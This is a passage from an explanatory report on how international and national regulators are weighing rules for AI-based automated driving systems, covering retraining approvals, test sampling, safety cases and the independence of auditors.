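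The UN is still discussing how to treat AI. In December 2025, associations of car makers and suppliers submitted a paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, to clarify a statement on the use of AI that was apparently in the draft GTR. A separate UN working group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles. Its catalogue from April 2026 lists 23 risks, including distribution shift, poisoned training data and too few tests, and refers to ISO/PAS 8800 and other documents for ways to manage them. The United Kingdom proposed six more, including a lack of independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it. According to an early draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, existing rules may need a review of whether they cover testing and updating AI.

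That group is due to submit its document formally in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It will be a reference document, so a manufacturer will not break a rule by ignoring its advice on training data.

Japan wants to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. In a paper of October 2026, it lists three difficulties: outsiders can see little of how such a system decides, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the rules. This could take years, because the final proposals from the next phase of UN work are not due until January 2029.

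The Netherlands, in a proposal also from October 2026, suggested auditing the manufacturer's processes instead. The manufacturer would run an "AI management system" that covers how it handles data, develops and tests models, and controls changes. GlobalAutoRegs notes that this is meant to avoid both special tests for AI and a new approval for every model update.

That last aim is hard to reconcile with another UN paper on AI, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. That paper treats every retrained model as a new version that must be validated and assessed again. The stricter view fits the evidence better, because retraining can remove a safe behaviour even while average results improve. But requiring a full new approval every few weeks would delay corrections, such as a fix for cars that drive into roadworks. An audited process could be a reasonable substitute if it required the company to compare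 the old and new versions one behaviour at a time.

The United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency have raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do for tyres and lamps. A supplier could then go through one audit and sell to several car makers. The UK and the agency warn in their paper that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility might be unclear. For a learned policy, that information could include the dataset. Without it, a car maker that finds its cars passing vans too fast could not check whether the demonstrations were the cause.

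### Does an authority need to know how the policy learned?

The argument for leaving training out of the rules is that people on the street need a safe car, whatever it learned from. A requirement for 10,000 recorded passes at night would make no sense for the GIGAFLOW policy, which learned without recordings, and nobody knows what crash rate would result from training on 10,000 passes. Rules about results also stay valid when training methods change. For this reason, the mandate for the next phase of UN work calls for performance-based, technology-neutral proposals.

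The weakness of this argument is that an authority can test only a sample of situations. Suppose an ODD contains 10,000 distinct situations, and the policy fails in 20 of them. If the authority tests 100 situations at random, each failure has a 99% chance of escaping, so the chance that all 20 escape is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

Now suppose that 15 of the 20 failures are among 500 situations that training barely covered, and that the manufacturer has to disclose which situations those are. If the authority chooses its 100 tests from those 500, it has an 80% chance of missing any given one of the 15 failures, but only about a 3% chance of missing them all. The authority runs no more tests than before and sets no requirement on the training itself.

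Monitoring cars in use will find some of the remaining failures. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of any collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help, and must report every year on how the system performs. But collision reports come only after someone has been hurt, and evidence about rare events accumulates slowly, as the mileage calculations showed.

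Both sides can get much of what they want through the safety case. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the safety case has to show that the system meets "outcome-focused requirements". These fix the outcome but let the manufacturer choose the evidence. The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to demonstrate safe control in conditions that the tests left out. A list of what the policy's training recordings or simulator left out is an obvious part of such a demonstration. Authorities could ask for this list without waiting for an amendment.

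Whether an approval review examines training data and training simulators will depend on the assessors. The EU regulation includes a model report that lists what they should review: the system's description, the manufacturer's safety concept and analysis, its testing and how much that testing covers, its tools and their credibility, the recorded data, cyber security, and the operating manual. The report has no separate heading for training data or training simulators. An assessor could raise them under the safety analysis, but could also complete every heading without asking about them.

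The assessor's independence matters too. The draft GTR called for periodic independent audits of the safety management system, both internal and external, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Some companies already invite outside reviews, including Aurora, which develops driverless lorries in the United States. A third party reviewed Aurora's safety case in 2026, but Aurora's chief executive sits on the reviewer's board. This connection makes a favourable verdict weaker evidence on its own, though it doesn't show that the review was lenient. Outsiders therefore need to see which evidence the reviewer examined and whether it included what the driving system was trained on.
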